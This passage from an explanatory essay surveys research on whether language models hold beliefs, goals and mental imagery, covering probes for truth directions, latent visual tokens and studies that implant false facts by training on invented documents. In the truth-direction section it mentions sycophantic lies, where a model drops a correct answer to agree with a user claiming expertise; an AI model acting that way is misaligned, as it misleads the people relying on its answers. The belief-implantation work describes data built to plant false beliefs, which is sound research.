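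This looks like the separate storage that Ramsey and colleagues doubted. But after the edit, the model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could also name the tower when given the city. The edit seems to have changed what follows the words "Eiffel Tower" more than it changed a belief about where the tower is.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more thoroughly whether models believe facts that researchers implant in them. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the real 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns.

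They compared three ways of implanting facts. AlphaEdit, a more recent method for making targeted changes to the weights, did poorly on almost everything. Putting the fact in the prompt worked well until someone challenged the model. The most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Models trained this way applied the fact to new problems and usually defended it.

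So the most targeted edits produced the least belief-like results, and training that did not try to locate the fact produced the best. This gives Ramsey and colleagues some support, at least for weights. But AlphaEdit may have failed partly because the researchers had to break each detailed story into many short statements linking a subject to an object, which is the form the method works on.

Even the document method could produce inconsistent answers. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It would be unclear what a thought logger should record for this model. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like cases in which people neither quite believe nor quite disbelieve something.

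Language models can also hold information in their activations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new facts in that part of the prompt. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent before training. Under pressure, it abandoned the new fact more often than models trained on documents about a single fact abandoned theirs.

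They also used a Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words, to check whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared internally while the model answered. These words appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. This is useful evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending to accept the false facts, although a model could doubt something without activating any of these words.

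Facts in a language model's prompt can easily be added or removed one at a time, like Henry's memory of the keys. Ramsey and colleagues' network stored all its information in its weights, so adding a fact meant training it again. A language model also keeps information in its activations, which are separate for each word of the text. The objection therefore applies much better to what a model learned in training than to the information in its prompt.

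### Is there a direction for truth?

A thought logger would also need to know which of the propositions that a model represents it takes to be true. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein suggest looking for an internal mark that distinguishes true from false sentences and that the model uses to decide on its output. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they set out four requirements for such a mark, which a model can meet to different degrees:

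- Accuracy: it should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, for instance by not marking both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

The leading candidate for a belief in a neural network is a direction in its activation space. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could separate true statements from false ones in language models, and that the directions they found carried over to new sets of statements. The probes might only be picking up on wording, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well short word sequences could predict truth without any access to the model. These predictions did little better than guessing on most of the sets, and the probes carried over to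 new sets substantially better than wording alone. The probes' accuracy on simple facts is not in much doubt.

Negation is a good test of coherence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on statements with "not". A probe scores 1 if it ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 if it performs at chance, and 0 if it ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored nearly 1 on the plain statements and about 0 on the negated ones.

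A probe can get everything backwards if it detects whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The last two columns agree for plain statements and disagree for negated ones. If we score true statements as 1 and false ones as −1, and score plain statements as 1 and negated ones as −1, the match is the product of the two scores. In layer 7, a direction that behaves like this product accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and a direction for truth itself accounted for about 10 per cent. The two were about equal by layer 12, and in the middle layers the direction for truth accounted for more. Probes from those layers also worked on negated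 statements.

This is some of the better evidence that a model works out whether a whole statement is true. It also helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about negation, since many of them looked at a single layer. Differences between models may be another reason. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this explanation on several Llama models and six topics, but it counted any score above 0.5 on negated statements as a success, which is a low bar for coherence.

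Uniformity is more doubtful. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The network represented whether the longer statements were true, but in a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the direction considerably.

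To explain this, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others that work for only one. Probes carried over well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists. The sycophantic answers may not all have been lies, though, because the model might sometimes have changed its mind when a user claimed to have a doctorate in mathematics.

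When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions for particular kinds of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. A probe can therefore find a direction that predicts truth almost everywhere even if the model makes little use of it.

Whether a model uses what it represents also depends on its training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In every model, probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with or without "not". Before this training, several models did not use this information when asked about negated statements, and the training largely corrected this. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the same representation could be more belief-like in the assistant than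 in the model it came from, even if its accuracy had not changed.

A truth direction would not show that the model's format is propositional, since a map can also be accurate or inaccurate. The probes in these experiments show how the model classifies a sentence it has just processed, not the form in which it stores information about Paris.

### Goals

There is no similar body of work on goals. A direction that made a model talk about winning at chess might represent winning as a goal, a prediction or just a topic. Chalmers thinks part of what it means to want something is to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Researchers could apply this to the robot by changing only its belief about whether the guest is left-handed. If the robot wants the guest to reach the cup, it should now put the cup on the other side, but if it only has a habit of putting cups on the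 left, it should keep putting them there.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds good evidence that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether their behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Their play in games suggests they can make the right kind of plans. But a model that pursues a goal in one game and drops it when someone rewords the prompt may only be following the prompt. The robot test would be more convincing if the same goal appeared in several different tasks, and if changing one belief changed the robot's actions appropriately in all of them.

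## What do language models use when they solve imagery tasks?

Psychologists have a task that seemed to require a mental picture. The task is to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, place a capital J at the bottom, and say what the result looks like. The answer is an umbrella. A log of a model's beliefs could record that the model takes the shape to be an umbrella without showing whether the model pictured the shape or described it.

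People who imagine the shape correctly usually see an umbrella. By the end of 2025, a few language models did better on such tasks than the average person, although they received and produced only words.

### Why the umbrella seemed to need a picture

*Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) responded to experiments in which nobody could find the second reading of the duck-rabbit in a mental image. Those experiments suggested that an image might be only a stored interpretation, such as "duck". The pictorial account seems to predict that people should be able to find the second reading, as Slezak (1992) points out in *When Can Visual Images Be Re-Interpreted?*

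Twelve students heard six sequences of instructions like the one above and guessed after each step what object would emerge. They were never right after the first step, and right only 4 per cent of the time after the second. At the end they drew what they had imagined. When the drawing showed they had built the shape correctly, they had named the intended object 48 per cent of the time, and the umbrella 10 times out of 11. In a similar experiment, nobody named the object on any of the 14 trials in which they had built the wrong shape. This suggests that participants were probably recognising a shape rather than guessing from the names of its parts. However, Slezak questions the method on several grounds in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*

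Nothing we know about D and J as letters, such as their sounds or their places in the alphabet, implies an umbrella. The answer depends on their geometry. Finke and colleagues concluded that mental images contain geometric information that people can use to recognise something new. This is a narrower conclusion than that people need a picture, because a description can contain geometry too:

```
Turning left:   right → top, top → left, left → bottom, bottom → right

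D:              straight stroke on the left, curve bulging to the right
D turned left:  straight stroke at the bottom, curve bulging to the top
With the J:     below the straight stroke, a stem with a hook at its lower end
```

A dome on a hooked stem is an umbrella. Solving the task this way requires four replacement rules, a description of each letter and some knowledge of what umbrellas look like. A language model could have learned all of this from text.

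### Sixty imaginary shapes

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave the task to people and language models. They took 12 items from the 1989 study and wrote 48 new ones, which the models could not have seen in training. In one of the new items, two lowercase o's are side by side, a third o is on top of them and a v is underneath. The result could be an ice cream or a bunch of balloons.

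One hundred people each heard recordings of 15 of the 60 items, so that the look of a printed letter could not influence them. They were not allowed to draw. Because many items had several reasonable answers, 376 other people graded the responses. They saw a picture of the finished shape and rated how well it represented an answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also graded every answer, and their ratings made up half of each score.

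| Who answered | Mean score | p value against people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | .590 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With 18 comparisons, some could look significant by chance, so McCarty and Morales lowered the usual threshold of .05 to .05/18, or .0028. Of the four models the paper lists as significantly beating people, three meet this threshold and OpenAI's o3 does not.

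The graders who supplied half of each score knew which object each item was meant to produce, so I put little weight on small gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 0.8 is harder to dismiss. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

GPT-5's score rose as it reasoned more before answering, from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high, though the increase from medium to high was not statistically significant. When o3 had to generate an image at each step and use it, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did about as well with images as without.

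### Three explanations and a fourth

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for how language models solve imagery tasks. A model that has never processed an image could work from propositions alone, using what people have written about shapes. A model also trained on images could have absorbed visual information but stored it in a language-like format. Or a model could form and transform something like a picture. They lean towards the view that models use propositions, and suggest that language alone may be enough for the task.

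The paper's best evidence for the propositional reading is the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning consists of words. But a model can use words to write out coordinates, or even rows of 0s and 1s, and every extra word also gives the network another pass through its layers. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning but not its content.

The result with generated images is weaker evidence. A separate tool, GPT-image-1, drew them for o3, and image generators often make mistakes when combining parts. A person who had to rely on someone else's bad sketches might also do worse. McCarty and Morales use this difficulty with combining parts to argue against inner pictures, since a model that can't compose images should not be able to solve the task with them. But producing a convincing image is much harder than filling cells in a small grid, and the Sokoban network plans on grids even though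 it can't draw.

We also can't infer what happens inside a model from the fact that it takes in and produces words, as Othello-GPT's record of the board shows. McCarty and Morales did not examine any activations, and they had no access to the internals of the models that beat people. The open models, which researchers can inspect, all scored below people. Qwen 3, trained on text, scored 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, which also takes images, scored 1.99. That difference was not significant, and both models did too badly for us to learn much about the first two explanations by comparing them.

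McCarty and Morales suggest a fourth possibility, that imagining where things are is a separate ability from imagining how they look. Some people with aphantasia seem to have the first ability without the second. A language model could also track the positions and directions of strokes without representing their appearance. This seems at least as plausible as a purely verbal strategy, because the task is mostly about how strokes fit together. It would not settle whether the model's representations are pictorial or propositional.

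### Do positions survive the move into language?

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. A vision encoder turns the image into activations, an adapter converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. McCarty and Morales cite a study of such models to support the claim that pictorial information disappears very early in the language model and becomes linguistic, but the study's results are more mixed.

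Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, asked three open models simple questions about scatter plots, such as where the red square was. Linear probes could read each point's coordinates from the vision encoders with 100 per cent accuracy, even though the models often gave wrong coordinates in their answers. In the language layers the three models differed:

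- In LLaVA-OneVision, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In LLaMA-3.2, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the level of the vision encoder.
- In InternVL3, it stayed relatively high throughout.

So only one of the three fits the description of an early and lasting loss. Even there, the probes show only that a weighted sum can no longer extract the coordinates, not that the information has become linguistic.

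In the same study, the researchers took two plots that differed in some relevant way and swapped only the activations at the patches containing the dots. At the first layer of the vision encoder, this always changed the answer to fit the other plot, as expected, since a swap there amounts to replacing that part of the image. In deeper layers it worked less often, because the relevant information had spread to other patches. The picture-like arrangement therefore starts to weaken before the information reaches the language model.

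Tartaglini and colleagues also gave the models the correct coordinates as text. This helped LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision considerably with questions about individual points. But on questions about a whole cloud of 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables were strongly correlated, the list made all three models perform worse. This is at most a hint that the models judge a cloud's overall shape from something other than a list of its points, because they might just handle long lists of numbers badly.

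Image information can still affect the later language layers, sometimes for the worse. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that blocking some of this information in those layers improved a model's perception. The blocked information came from parts of the activations that hardly varied between images.

All these models were given a real image. A model that has to build an umbrella from instructions alone receives no image, so it has to construct any spatial arrangement itself.

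### A model trained to imagine

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train that ability directly. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, they built Mirage on top of a vision-language model. Normally, a language model converts its last activation into a word and takes that word as its next input. Mirage can produce a special marker and then, for four steps, use its last activation itself as the next input. These activations, called latent visual tokens, are meant to work like a sketch that the model makes for itself.

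To train it, Yang and colleagues prepared a helper image for each problem, such as a maze with the correct route marked in red arrows. The model's own image-processing part turned this into a list of features for each patch, and averaging reduced all the patches to four lists. In the first stage of training, the model learned to produce latent tokens similar to these four lists as well as the right words:

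loss = mismatch with the helper image + γ × error in the words

In the second stage, they removed the first term and trained only on the words.

On the maze task, Mirage found a correct route 58 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the same model trained to reason only in words. Skipping the first stage lowered Mirage's score to 52 per cent, and skipping the second lowered it to 21 per cent. But a model trained to give the route without any reasoning scored 72 per cent, and adding latent tokens raised this only to 76 per cent.

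It is doubtful whether the tokens are sketches by Kosslyn's test. Suppose one patch has the features (1, 0) for an arrow and its neighbour has (0, 1) for a wall. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and would be the same if the arrow and the wall swapped places. The average preserves the arrangement only if the features also encode each patch's position. Yang and colleagues found that after training the tokens were still closer to image features than to words, but that could be true even if no later computation used them.

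### Replacing the sketch with noise

Several groups tested this in 2026 by replacing latent tokens with values unrelated to the problem. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every latent token in Monet, a later model of the same kind, with the same set of numbers for all images and questions. Monet's accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. Mirage also did about as well when random noise replaced its tokens. The original tokens were very similar from one problem to the next, so they could not have contained much information about any particular image.

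Li and colleagues then rewrote Monet's training data to describe in sentences what each helper image showed. A model trained on these descriptions beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks. This is a practical reason to prefer words, but the comparison is with tokens that contributed almost nothing.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found the same in four models. For each model and benchmark, at least one way of replacing the tokens changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Even tokens made from the correct helper image hardly improved the answers. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which the helper image was often a crop of the original and so added little to what the model could already see.

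They therefore designed a task in which the helper image would be useful, and it closely resembles mental rotation. The model sees a shape like a Tetris piece before and after a turn. It then has to apply the same turn to a different piece and choose the result from four options. They retrained their own model, LanteRn, with helper images that showed the rotation, and varied what it received in place of the sketch:

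| Source of the latent tokens | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| The correct helper image | 0.86 |
| The model itself | 0.33 |
| A helper image from another problem | 0.30 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |
| Guessing | 0.25 |

The model had not learned to make its own sketches, although it could use them. A version trained with empty placeholders, which provided the extra steps without a helper image, scored 0.34, so the model's own tokens added nothing. The score of 0.86 is good evidence that later processing can use a state derived from an image, but it doesn't show how. The network could be comparing the parts of the shape with those of each option, or extracting a single fact, such as the angle of the turn.

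### Making the sketch matter

In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) tested how much four models, including Mirage and Monet, depend on their imagery tokens and on the written reasoning around them. They removed the tokens, shuffled them or replaced them with tokens from another problem, then did the same to the written reasoning. Changing the words usually lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than changing the tokens did. Luo and colleagues point out that training on words alone can't prevent this reliance on words, because a model that writes the right words gets the same score whether or not it uses its imagery tokens.

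Their remedy is to penalise the model for ignoring the sketch. During training, the model predicts each next word twice, once with its latent tokens and once with the image and the tokens hidden. It also tries to match a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself that knows the correct answer:

loss = distance from the teacher − λ × distance from the prediction without the tokens

The second term rewards the model when the tokens change its predictions. Before this training, disturbing the first group of tokens changed 15 to 17 per cent of final answers and did not lower accuracy. Afterwards it changed 29 to 37 per cent and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Because the training directly rewards this dependence on the tokens, the rise in average score across nine benchmarks, from 59.7 to 62.4 per cent, is better evidence than the dependence itself that the tokens now contain something useful.

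*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes a more drastic method, which blocks the model's other routes to the image before it answers, so that visual information has to pass through the latent state. Better scores alone would not show whether such methods succeed. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested the contents of latent tokens separately from the markers around them and found that two equally accurate methods can rely on the tokens in very different ways.

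Luo and colleagues define the content of their tokens as whatever information from the image is relevant to the answer. They don't claim that the tokens are pictures, or require any token to correspond to a part of the scene. Their shuffling test moved whole groups of tokens from one reasoning step to another without changing the arrangement within each group, which is what would carry the content in a picture.
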